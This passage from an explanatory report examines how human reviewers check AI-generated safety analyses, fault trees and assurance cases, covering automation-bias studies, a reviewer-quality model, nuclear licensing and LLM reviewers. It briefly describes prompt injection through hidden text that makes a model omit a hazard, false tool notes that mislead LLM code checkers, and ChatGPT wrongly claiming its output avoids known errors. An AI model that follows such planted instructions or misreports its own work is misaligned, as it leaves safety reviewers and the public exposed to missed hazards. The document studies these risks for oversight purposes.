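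The evidence for step-by-step explanations has a similar weakness, since the radiologists may have done better with them partly because the advice itself was better. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis and 65 percent for the first item on the list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was equally correct in all three formats, the step-by-step explanations no longer had a significant advantage. They point out that this also removed the cases where the advice made the most difference.

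Citations can mislead in a similar way. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, showed 46 dermatology physicians a language model's answers with the sources it cited. When a physician had initially been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so a persuasive wrong answer may have influenced both their view of the sources and their final choice.

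These results are easier to reconcile if we consider how much work an explanation saves the person checking it. Summarizing earlier research, Liu and Gao (2026) say in *Trusting the Tool* that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when verifying the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If the explanation is that two brake pumps share a power supply, a reviewer can check it against one line on a wiring diagram. An explanation that they share nothing may sound equally convincing, but checking it means going through the whole diagram.

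Liu and Gao found a related difference when language models did the checking. They asked models to look for security flaws in code and added false notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. Notes that marked a missing safeguard as present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. The reverse error, marking an existing safeguard as missing, never significantly lowered accuracy, often because the model looked for the safeguard and found it.

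### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who writes down an answer before seeing the machine's has to search for evidence first, and any disagreement between the two answers is then obvious. The person's answer also becomes an anchor, which may offset the pull of the machine's. Liu and Gao report that this procedure reduces over-reliance, but it requires the person to do the whole task every time, even when the machine would have been right.

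Answering before seeing a model's advice does not fully protect people from following that advice when it is wrong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered every question on their own before they saw the model's answer. Their accuracy then rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their own answer about a third of the time. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so this share might have been higher if the physicians had not answered on their own beforehand. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the improvement may have come simply from thinking again.

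*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which some clinicians received the AI's opinion first and others formed their own first. Both groups made better diagnoses than clinicians using conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone. The main reason for asking clinicians to decide first is to make them more likely to reject wrong advice, and better average accuracy does not show which order achieved this.

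## Whether reviewers check a generated safety analysis less well

A radiologist who doubts a suggested rating can look at the mammogram again. An engineer who reviews a generated hazard analysis has a more open question to answer, namely what else could go wrong, and the analysis may be the only list of answers on the desk. Several researchers think this makes generated analyses easy to trust too much. Their argument has four premises:

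1. Reviewers spend most of their effort on the entries in front of them.
2. The gravest errors are often missing entries.
3. Checking the listed entries does not reveal the missing ones.
4. The more reliable the software's output is, the less people check it.

The argument concerns generate-then-review, in which software drafts the whole analysis and a person then checks it. If all four premises are true, a serious hazard that the software leaves out will probably remain missing from the final analysis.

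No controlled experiment seems to have tested the argument on safety engineers. A search up to early December 2026 found no study in which one group reviewed a generated fault tree, FMEA or HAZOP with known gaps while another group worked without it. Siddique calls for such studies, and Stein concedes that direct evidence from nuclear regulation is limited. The argument therefore rests on reasoning and on experiments with programmers, pilots and doctors.

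### Where reviewers spend their effort

The closest test comes from programming. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers reviewed programs containing planted faults. Those who first saw a review by ChatGPT found barely any of the planted faults that ChatGPT had missed, some of which were serious. Their final reviews listed more issues than those of any other group, but no more of the planted faults than reviews done entirely by hand.

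This is good evidence that a list directs reviewers' attention, but weaker evidence that it does harm, because ChatGPT's findings seem to have roughly made up for what the developers missed by searching less. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a similar outcome from a controlled study of expert developers. Reviews written by language models shifted the developers' attention and led them to more low-severity problems, but not to more high-severity ones. The reviews saved no time and did not make the developers more confident.

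Safety engineers might behave differently because they are trained to look for missing hazards. An engineer who no longer has to write 200 rows could also spend the saved hours on unusual cases, but only if managers leave those hours in the schedule, which Siddique doubts will happen.

### Missing rows and wrong rows

When a safety analysis leaves out an entry, reviewers have nothing to dispute, so the omission is hard to correct. EASA's reviewers faced this problem with the Falcon 7X's control unit.

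A hazard that is listed but misjudged can be just as dangerous as one left off the list. Boeing's engineers listed unintended activation of MCAS but rated its severity too low. The language models that Wu and colleagues tested misclassified about one in seven safety risks as ordinary quality issues.

The premise therefore depends heavily on the word "often", and nobody seems to have counted how many accidents trace back to a missing entry and how many to a wrong one. The two are also hard to separate, because a wrong severity rating early on can lead engineers to skip the methods that would have uncovered the details, which causes omissions later.

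### Whether a list can show its own gaps

A reviewer who checks entries one at a time will not find a missing one, but reading the whole list sometimes reveals a gap in a pattern. If the brake analysis includes "pressure stays on after the driver lifts the foot" for channel A but not for channel B, an attentive reader will ask why. Links between entries also help reviewers notice gaps. When Tetteh and colleagues had their STPA tool analyse itself, one hazard in the result was that these links could be lost or point to the wrong place, which would keep reviewers from noticing gaps in coverage.

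A pattern in the table helps reviewers notice only the gaps that break it. The power supply shared by the two brake pumps is missing from both channels, so the table looks symmetrical. Software that writes tidy tables may make such an omission harder to suspect, because it fills in the gaps that a reader could have spotted.

According to the same self-analysis, someone could also create an invisible gap deliberately by hiding text in the system description that the model treats as an instruction, for example to leave out a hazard or play it down. Every link in the finished analysis could still be intact.

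Experiments on reviewing can also miss the problem, because they test only how people judge the items on the list. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned experiment on computer security. In the pilot, each participant received two scenarios, each with five realistic and five bogus threats, and had to pick out the realistic ones. Some groups had help from a language model. Even a perfect score would not show whether a participant would notice a threat missing from the list.

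### Checking less as the output improves

A better generator can make the finished analysis slightly worse even if the reviewer still does some checking. Suppose a generator gets 20 rows wrong in a 200-row analysis of the brake, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, leaving 4. A better generator gets only 6 rows wrong, but the reviewer now reads faster and catches only 30 percent of the errors, leaving 4.2 on average.

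The numbers in this example are invented, and it works only if checking drops steeply. The reviewer of the better generator would break even by catching just one error in three. The experiments on pilots, students and doctors make some drop likely, but not necessarily one this large. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* also found that people whose aid was initially 90 percent reliable were less likely to report a small decline than people in the comparison condition.

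When the software improves, it is sensible to check less for the kinds of error that have become rarer. But a reviewer gets feedback only on the rows that exist. After checking 2,000 correct rows, an engineer has learned a lot about how well the software writes rows but almost nothing about what it leaves out. A new version could improve the wording and the severity scores while still omitting just as many shared power supplies, and the reviewer would trust it more anyway.

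The catch rate may also fall because the better generator has stopped making easy mistakes, leaving only those that even a careful reader would overlook. A company that measured a fall from 80 to 30 percent therefore could not conclude that its reviewers had become careless. To find out, it would have to plant the same errors in the output of the old and new generators.

### Generated analyses compared with a colleague's

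Much of the argument also applies to human work. Someone reviewing a colleague's fault tree concentrates on what is in it and can miss what has been left out. Only the claim about reliable output is specific to software, though people trust experienced colleagues in a similar way.

The larger difference arises before the review. When engineers write an analysis themselves, at least one person searches for hazards without a list to follow, and generate-then-review omits that search. Suppose an engineer would find 85 percent of the hazards, the software would find 65 percent, and a reviewer always finds a fifth of whatever is missing. The reviewed analysis then contains 88 percent of the hazards if the engineer wrote it and 72 percent if the software did, although the reviewer did equally well both times.

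A useful experiment would therefore need to measure both the effect of trusting a machine and how much is lost when nobody makes the initial search. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same incomplete fault tree, telling one group that a colleague drew it and the other that software did. A third group could draw its own tree from the same system description.

### Siddique's model of the competence shadow

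Siddique's 2026 paper models the share of all hazards that a finished analysis will contain when an engineer reviews a draft written by AI. It uses the term "competence shadow" for the way the draft narrows the engineer's thinking. The model assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85 percent of hazards and the software alone finds 65 percent. It also assumes that the reviewer keeps everything the software found, so the shadow affects only the search for the remaining 35 percent.

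Four mechanisms weaken that search:

| Mechanism | Siddique's assumption | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| The generated list narrows what the engineer can think of | 80 percent of possible failures stay within view | 0.8 |
| Most of the effort goes into verifying entries | 30 percent is left for independent search | 0.3 |
| The engineer doubts findings that the software did not make | The engineer keeps 70 percent of them | 0.7 |
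| Managers shorten the schedule | 24 hours instead of 40 | 0.6 |

Multiplied together, the factors give about 0.10, so the reviewer retains only a tenth of the normal ability to find hazards. If *a* is the share that the software finds, *h* the share that the engineer would find alone and *s* the product of the four factors, the result for a single reviewer is:

Q = a + (1 − a) × s × h = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

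The review adds only three percentage points, and the finished analysis is 17 points worse than the one the engineer would have produced alone. If the shadow had no effect, the same formula would give 0.95.

Siddique compares this with three other ways of working, including human-first, in which a person completes an analysis before seeing the software's output.

| Way of working | What happens | Siddique's result |
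|---|---|---|
| Generate-then-review | Software drafts the analysis and a person checks it | 0.68 |
| Independent analysis | People and software work separately, then combine their findings | 0.88 |
| Limited assistance | People do the analysis and software does only auxiliary tasks | 0.84 |
| Human-first | A person completes an analysis, then the software suggests additions | 0.90 |

As Siddique acknowledges, none of the inputs comes from measurements of safety engineers. Siddique chose values that seemed plausible given earlier research on automation bias. The 0.68 therefore follows from assumptions and isn't evidence that real reviewers miss this much.

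Some of the paper's numbers also need correcting. It gives 0.74 as the software score at which generate-then-review matches the engineer alone, but setting Q to 0.85 in the formula and solving for *a* gives about 0.84. At 0.74, the reviewed analysis would reach only 0.76. The paper therefore understates how well the software has to score in its model.

The comparison with independent analysis is uneven, because Siddique gives that arrangement three people and generate-then-review only one. With one person, independent analysis scores about 0.84 instead of 0.88. This is below the 0.85 for the engineer working without software, which can't be right, because adding a second list to the engineer's own can't remove hazards from it. The error comes from a fixed allowance of 12 percent for hazards that everyone overlooks, which is inconsistent with the assumption that the engineer overlooks only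 15 percent in total. With three people, the software hardly matters, since setting its score to zero lowers the result only from 0.879 to 0.878.

The two arrangements still rank in the same order under a fairer comparison. Siddique's formula gives 0.73 for three reviewers of a generated analysis, well below 0.88.

The human-first arrangement does better partly because its formula starts from the engineer's full 0.85 and can only add to it. But managers who know that software will fill the gaps might cut the engineer's time in this arrangement too. If they cut it by 15 percent, and the engineer found 15 percent fewer hazards as a result, the outcome would be 0.81.

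As long as the software finds only 65 percent of the hazards, the guesses about the shadow matter less than one might expect. Even if each of the four mechanisms reduced the reviewer's score by only 10 percent, the result would be just under 0.85. The engineer's score relative to the software's matters far more. If the software alone finds at least as many hazards as the engineer, generate-then-review cannot do worse than the engineer in this model, however careless the review. If the software's score is above about 0.91, generate-then-review also does better than human-first. Nobody knows whether current language models reach either level, because scoring them against an expert's list does not show what share of all hazards they find.

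### Mistakes that reviewers do not expect

Thomas applied STPA to the supervision of ChatGPT. The controller is a human STPA expert who gives ChatGPT instructions, corrects its results and finally accepts them. The expert receives as feedback the proposed results, ChatGPT's review of its own work, and its assurances that the work is correct.

The expert can make several unsafe decisions, such as giving incomplete instructions, failing to correct a faulty result, or accepting it. Thomas then looks for reasons why a competent person would do this. One is the speed of the output. An expert who receives many entries at once may take shortcuts, such as flagging only the mistakes that people typically make and skipping to the next obviously flawed entry.

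The feedback can also mislead reviewers. ChatGPT may correctly list all the common traps in the *STPA Handbook* and then wrongly state that its results avoid them. If a student listed the traps correctly, that would be fair evidence that the student understood the method. ChatGPT also tends to change little beyond the wording that the expert objected to, which makes each round of review look more productive than it was.

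Reviewers could also miss mistakes for a reason other than automation bias. People who teach STPA have spent years learning which mistakes beginners make. An expert who looks for those mistakes could check a generated analysis as carefully as ever and still do worse, because the software may make different ones. Telling that expert to be more vigilant would achieve little. A list of the software's typical mistakes might help more, but somebody would have to revise it for every new model.

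An STPA shows how supervision could go wrong, but not how often it does. Thomas calls the diagram simplified and incomplete, and the observations behind it come from one long conversation in 2024 about a satellite. Still, Thomas points out that pairing a person with a chatbot can equally combine their weaknesses, which undermines the common assumption that it automatically combines their strengths.

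### Slow reviews and nuclear licensing

A nuclear regulator may spend years on a single application. Stein, who directs nuclear energy innovation work at the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, asks what happens when the regulator's own staff use AI. They might use it to summarise the application, compare the application with the requirements or flag anomalies, whoever wrote the safety analysis.

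Slow review has advantages that a pilot facing a false engine alert lacks. Staff have time to think, several layers of people look at the same application, and reviewers must justify their decisions in writing. Novel technical issues may also get a separate verification.

However, each advantage depends on people continuing to think for themselves. A written justification that only repeats the AI's reasoning meets the requirement without adding a check. Extra layers of review may add as little as the second student did in Skitka's flight simulation. Stein worries that reviewers may gradually lose practice, treat the lack of a warning from the AI as evidence that no problem exists, and stop reading the long technical documents behind its summaries. The organisation could keep working at the same pace throughout and not notice anything wrong.

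One less convincing example is a review aid with 95 percent accuracy, which Stein suggests may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. A reviewer who checked 200 of its findings would find about ten errors, and so should learn that checking is needed. The concern makes more sense for an aid that errs once in several thousand findings, or one whose errors reviewers miss even when they check.

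In its guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects companies that run nuclear plants to justify what they automate and to show that operators can take over when the automation fails. Stein notes that this guidance does not cover how the NRC conducts its own reviews.

The question is becoming practical. In *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026), Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, says that AI is already shortening licensing reviews and that the agency is testing how far automated tools can improve its work. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) describes a push from outside the agency to cut approval times for new reactors to 18 months, as the Trump administration tries to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

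Staff could save months without checking less if software took over slow tasks such as searching old filings and comparing documents, which could leave them more time for difficult questions. But they would also save time if they had begun to read summaries instead of the analyses themselves. In Siddique's model, shorter schedules are one of the four mechanisms that weaken a review, and here the 18-month target would apply whether or not the tools find any hazards.

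An agency could measure whether its reviewers check generated analyses less well. Stein proposes tracking how often reviewers accept or change the AI's recommendations, how thoroughly they verify them, and how many deliberately inserted errors they find in blind tests. The acceptance rate is hard to interpret, since it should rise when the AI improves. The number of inserted errors found is more informative, especially if some of those errors are omissions.

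### A company that doubled its code output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers and almost 200,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. By the end, the company attributed about 90 percent of all pull requests to AI.

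The company had about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only one and a half times as many human reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares imply that the number of changes without any human review rose roughly ninefold. Yet the share of changes the company had to undo fell slightly, because reversions per developer rose more slowly than output. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there.

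This does not fit the expectation that less human checking will quickly show up as worse results. Another finding suggests that people are not more lenient towards a machine's work. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written changes were just as likely to receive a human review, drew about 9 percent more comments, and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first review to acceptance. Reviewers seem to have checked less mainly because they had so much more to check.

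*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined a broader sample, public code from 224 organisations, and its results are less reassuring. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 points lower for those with it. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46 percent for the others, so most of the decline can't be due to trust in AI output unless much of the AI use went undetected.

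The reversion rate may have stayed steady because human reviewers never caught many of the faults that lead to reversions, because the automated reviewers took over that task, or because the AI-written code contained fewer such faults. He and colleagues cannot tell which of these explanations apply. They regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that counting reversions and quick fixes misses undiscovered defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unusually favourable conditions for using AI.

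Errors in code come to light sooner than errors in a safety analysis. A faulty change often fails a test, crashes or annoys a customer within days, and a developer reverses it. An omission in a fault tree can go unnoticed for years. In the example brake, the shared power supply fails on one trip in ten thousand, so a test car making ten trips a day would have about a 70 percent chance of going a whole year without the failure that would reveal the missing row.

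## Safety cases written and reviewed by AI

Leaving the power supply out of the fault tree is most harmful when the tree becomes evidence in the brake's safety case. Researchers and tool makers now use language models to write safety cases, to look for weaknesses in them and to review them. Many prefer the term "assurance case", which also covers security and reliability.

Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, quotes the international standard on the subject, which calls for a sound argument, meaning one whose premises are true and whose conclusion follows from them. A language model can write sentences that follow from one another without any information about a particular brake, but the truth of the premises depends on that brake.

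### From claim to evidence

A common method starts with an argument pattern, a template from earlier safety cases with blanks for the details of a new system. The engineer gives the model the pattern, a description of the system, the rules of the notation and often a finished example. The model fills in the blanks, repeats a branch for each hazard and attaches evidence at the bottom. For the example brake, part of the result might be:

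```
Claim: The brake is acceptably safe for use on public roads
└── Argument: The design controls each identified hazard
    ├── Claim: After the loss of either channel, the driver can
    │   still stop a fully loaded car within the permitted distance
    │   └── Evidence: Track test report 14
    └── Claim: The driver will not lose both channels on one trip
        └── Argument: The channels fail independently
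            └── Evidence: Fault tree of the brake
```

Report 14 may be a real report about stopping with one channel, but if the test car carried only a driver, the report does not support the claim about a fully loaded car. A program that checks only whether the cited file exists would not detect this error.

The argument about independent channels may come from a pattern written for brakes with two power supplies. This brake has only one, so the pattern doesn't fit, even though the model has filled in every blank.

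A model can also drop a qualifier. Suppose the engineers wrote that the driver can stop within the permitted distance "if a workshop has changed the brake fluid in the past two years". If the model leaves out that condition, the claim also covers cars with older fluid, which nobody has tested. The shorter sentence is easier to read, and a reviewer who has not seen the original has no reason to question it.

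### A generated case for a self-driving system

Odu, Belle and Wang, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, tested the method on the part of an open-source self-driving system that predicts how nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move. They first wrote a hazard analysis and a safety case by hand. The safety case had 38 elements, including 15 claims and five pieces of evidence. They then asked GPT-4o to produce the same case, five times with detailed inputs and five times with little more than a one-sentence request.

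| Average similarity to the handwritten case | With detailed inputs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| Overlap of word sequences (BLEU) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.212 |

The inputs made a large difference, but they included material the researchers had produced while writing the case by hand, so GPT-4o was given much of the answer. Odu and colleagues say that writing such a case by hand often takes several months. Their experiment shows that a model can do some of the final writing, but not that it can do the earlier work.

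The handwritten case is also a doubtful standard. Two of its authors reviewed it and gave it high marks, but nobody from Baidu has checked it. It requires the average error in predicting a road user's position to stay within 0.001 metres, which seems implausible for any system predicting a pedestrian's path. It also assumes that the component has shown no erroneous behaviour and that road users move independently of one another, although drivers constantly react to one another.

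For the hazard analysis, Odu and colleagues combined each of the component's five functions with a single prompt word, "wrongly". This covers "wrongly predicts the future position of an obstacle" but not a missing or late prediction. If GPT-4o had scored a perfect 1.0 on every measure, it would have reproduced all these weaknesses.

More recent work gives models access to a company's files. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) applies this approach to an industrial case under the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's law on the security of digital products. A model that looks up documents before it writes should cite fewer invented ones, but it can still cite a real test report for a claim the test did not cover.

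### Turning claims into logic

Some researchers want ordinary software to assemble the argument or check its logic. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, describes a research tool that connects a top-level claim, the structure of the system and the available evidence using "theories", which are reusable arguments about particular methods of assurance. A reviewer can then focus on whether each theory applies to the system. However, engineers write their claims in English, and the tool can only use claims written in a logical notation.

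Bloomfield therefore tested whether a language model could translate them, using 285 anonymised claims from real safety cases. Gemini Pro reduced each claim to a subject, a verb and an object, so that "the pump supplies channel A" would become (pump, supplies, channel A). It then translated the result back into English for comparison with the original.

| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
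| Same meaning, minor differences | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

Many of the losses were qualifiers. "Socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities", and another claim lost the words "necessary to support safe operations". An error rate of 13 percent is serious because a conclusion usually depends on several claims. If it depends on ten and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten keep their meaning is about one in four.

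Translating back reveals many of these losses, but it can also hide an error. One entry in the data, "Threat assessment by system architecture", has no verb. If the model adds "is adequate" where the engineers meant "is performed", the English version will state that the threat assessment is adequate, which looks like a reasonable way to complete the phrase. The second translation is faithful to the first, so the comparison seems to confirm a claim the engineers never made. Bloomfield used this comparison to sort the 285 claims, so the true share of altered meanings could be higher than 13 percent.

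A failed translation can still be useful. Bloomfield suggests that a claim the model cannot translate may be too complex or incomplete and deserves a closer look. Filtering out phrases without verbs, forbidding new abbreviations and using a richer notation might prevent many of the errors.

### Graydon and Lehman's survey

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman looked for scientific support for the growing interest in these uses. They found 14 works: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Seven proposed using models to write all or part of an argument, six to look for reasons to doubt one, and four to translate parts of one into a formal notation. Some works proposed more than one use. Twelve listed better results as a hoped-for benefit, and six listed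 lower costs.

Only eight of the 14 described a test of whether the idea worked. Graydon and Lehman distinguish three kinds of test, and some works used more than one.

| Test | What the researchers did | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge check (four works) | Quizzed the model about the notation for safety arguments | The answers are in online manuals, and knowing the notation is different from knowing whether an aircraft is safe |
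| Replication check (six works) | Compared the model's output with arguments or doubts that people had written | The model may have seen the examples in training, and they were small academic examples |
| Comparison of models or prompts | Looked for the model or prompt that came closest to a human reference | It can identify the best model, but it relies on the same kind of reference as a replication check |

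In one knowledge check, the researchers asked 13 factual questions, such as whether a parent element can have several children, and set six small writing tasks. In some of the replication checks, they objected that the model had not produced the "right number" of doubts, but Graydon and Lehman ask what the right number would be.

They conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that would carry over to a full safety argument in any field. A real aircraft has to meet long standards on development, safety assessment, software and electronics, and the academic examples leave most of this out. The Baidu Apollo study is also a replication check. It avoids the problem of training data because the researchers wrote the reference case themselves. However, it covers only one component, and no outside expert has approved the reference case.

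Graydon and Lehman also doubt that the tools would save much money, since the thinking is the hard part and a model mostly saves typing. They want experiments on how well people supervise a model, which is a different task from writing an argument. If models are useful because they have learned common patterns and common doubts, engineers might get the same benefit from a printed list of them. None of the tests compared a model with such a list.

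One proposed standard is that a tool should be at least as effective as the alternatives. This is reasonable but hard to apply, because nobody knows how effective handwritten safety cases are. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that the same is true of most safety activities, because their effect is so hard to measure. The lack of evidence is therefore a reason to run better experiments on both AI-generated and handwritten safety cases, not proof that people write better ones.

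### Tools that look for doubts

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case, whether a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. One defeater for the claim that the brake channels fail independently is that both pumps might use the same power supply. Engineers answer a defeater with new evidence or a design change, or record it as a remaining risk.

Gohar and Lutz (*CoDefeater*, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two cases one at a time, with no description of either system, and asked it for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not hold. One case was about the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams, and the other was about whether a small drone has enough battery charge for its mission. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the 123 defeaters that people had written, partly matched more than a third,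 and missed 17.

The collider case was already public, so GPT-3.5 may have seen it in training. Its results were similar on the drone case, which the researchers had only recently written. This partly answers Graydon and Lehman's objection, although the drone case had only six claims on a familiar subject. GPT-3.5 also suggested five plausible defeaters that the researchers had overlooked. One was that the drone might use extra power to dodge birds, which sometimes attack drones.

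The 17 misses are more worrying than they seem from their number alone. Gohar and Lutz found that GPT-3.5 had trouble with defeaters that question an unstated assumption. One collider claim was about detecting the loss of a particular signal. The analysts had asked whether it was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 accepted that it was. Wrong premises of this kind are also the hardest errors for a human reviewer to find in a generated fault tree.

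Bloomfield had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro look for defeaters in an engineering project report and compared their lists. The models raised many of the same concerns, but Gemini included more doubts about the safety case itself. Neither found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, though both found the general class it belonged to. In the brake example, this would be like listing "unless a common cause disables both channels" without mentioning the power supply. An engineer could follow up the general warning or answer it with an equally general sentence.

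People who build tools that generate defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety case, argue that mistakes in them are relatively harmless. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, presents one such tool from the University of Toronto, whose defeater generation Critical Systems Labs has since added to its commercial software. An invented defeater only wastes the engineer's time, whereas an invented sensor in a safety case written by a model may make the engineer too confident in the design. Viger also wants the tool to support the manual search for defeaters, not replace it.

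Three reviewers assessed 171 of the tool's defeaters. About half gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5 percent were beyond repair. Eight practitioners then used the tool while developing safety cases and adopted about 32 percent of its suggestions. About 23 percent of the defeaters in this study were found only by people, and about 30 percent only by the model.

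These results answer part of the NASA criticism, because practitioners used the tool on a task and kept some of its output. However, the results do not show whether the practitioners found more of the serious problems than they would have with a checklist and the same amount of time. The argument about harmless mistakes also applies only to what is on the list. A long list of answered doubts can make a safety case look thoroughly tested when the most serious doubt is missing. In the programming experiment described earlier, developers who received ChatGPT's findings rarely found the faults it had missed. The practitioners in Viger's study found the tool especially useful after a first pass of their own, and using it that way should reduce this risk.

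Viger's group is also testing models that list which parts of a safety case a design change affects. Early results are good for narrow changes, such as replacing one argument pattern with another throughout the case. An omission from the list leads directly to false confidence. If the factory changes the brake's pumps and the model doesn't list the claim about stopping distance, that claim stays in the case, supported by an outdated test.

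Graydon and Lehman point out that many published defeaters, such as a power failure, are ordinary failure conditions. A good FMEA or fault tree should already contain them. Engineers who use a defeater tool to repeat that search may find something new, but if managers treat the tool as a replacement for the FMEA or fault tree, the safety case loses an analysis.

Sorting the suggestions takes time as well. The practitioners in Viger's study rejected about two thirds of them, and GPT-3.5 produced repetitive and far-fetched ones, including doubts about budgets. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses software to assess the quality of generated defeaters. This would save reading time, but the software could easily mistake an unusual doubt for a poor one.

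Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, also responded to the NASA survey, arguing that models can draft such documents as long as engineers restrict them to verifiable sources. This restriction should prevent invented evidence, but not the mistake with track test report 14, because anyone can verify that the report exists.

### Language models as reviewers

The people who review safety cases also struggle with their length. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do some of the reviewing.

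GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed three safety cases and one security case, all written by people. They judged each case on four criteria: whether the argument is easy to follow, whether its structure is correct, whether it is complete and unambiguous, and whether it withstands criticism. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, this produced 960 reviews.

The models gave similar marks on average, mostly around 3 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), but they disagreed about which cases deserved better marks. Their agreement ranged from about −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If a company had asked one of these models whether its safety case was acceptable, the answer would have depended heavily on which model it chose.

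The models also got simple facts wrong. In the safety case for a pump that gives patients pain medication, two claims have the same label, G3. The claim that the design mitigates overinfusion has no support, while the one about underinfusion does. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the unsupported claim in one review, but Gemini reported that both claims lacked support. All four models missed some unsupported claims, and sometimes a model missed all of them. An ordinary program could find every duplicate label and every claim with nothing below it, so companies have little reason to use a language model for these checks.

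Judging whether the evidence supports a claim requires more understanding, and the study could not test whether the models can do this. The cited documents were not public, so the models saw only their titles or descriptions. The models often criticised the cases for relying on documents they had not received. A human reviewer without those documents also could not notice that the test described in track test report 14 used a nearly empty car.

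A single researcher rated all 960 reviews, following guidelines agreed with a colleague. With detailed instructions and an example, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1.1 and 1.3 for informativeness, where 1 is best, but between 1.9 and 3.0 for usefulness. Its criticisms were well explained even when they did not help much. The ratings do not show what share of the real flaws the models found, because nobody had a complete list of them. All four models are also old by now, which weakens their particular mistakes as evidence about current models, but the limits of the test are still useful for designing a better one.

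### The document and the understanding behind it

Bloomfield would be cautious even if a model could write flawless safety cases, because some of the struggle of writing one forces people to understand the system. The rest of the struggle, such as formatting a diagram or finding a file, is just an obstacle. British nuclear regulators treat the safety case as a company's way of showing that it understands its plant. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby likewise expect an assurance case to document a nearly complete understanding of the system and its hazards.

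In the brake example, an engineer who has to justify the claim that "the channels fail independently" may trace each pump back to its power source and find that there is only one. The team can then fix the design before anyone reads the safety case. If a model writes the claim, nobody has to trace the pumps' power. The first team would know its brake better, but a similarity score would not measure that difference, and the two documents could be identical on every other page.

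A company should automate as much of the writing of a safety case as it can if only the document matters. But if the main value is the understanding engineers gain from writing it, the company should automate the tasks that get in the way of their thinking and leave the thinking to them. However, a tedious task can also prompt thinking. An engineer who looks for a test report on a fully loaded car and cannot find one may realise that nobody did the test.

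Bloomfield expects that engineers may one day have to justify not using AI, and arguing with a model about possible defeaters may build understanding. In Bloomfield's experience with ChatGPT and Gemini, the dialogue was helpful, but the search for defeaters was "somewhat addictive" and could displace actual thinking. These are one expert's impressions, and Bloomfield calls for evaluations that measure AI's effect on understanding separately from its effect on efficiency.

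### The Nimrod safety case

Writing a safety case by hand does not guarantee understanding either, as the loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 shows. The aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

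The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. In his official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and another 30 percent "Unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*.

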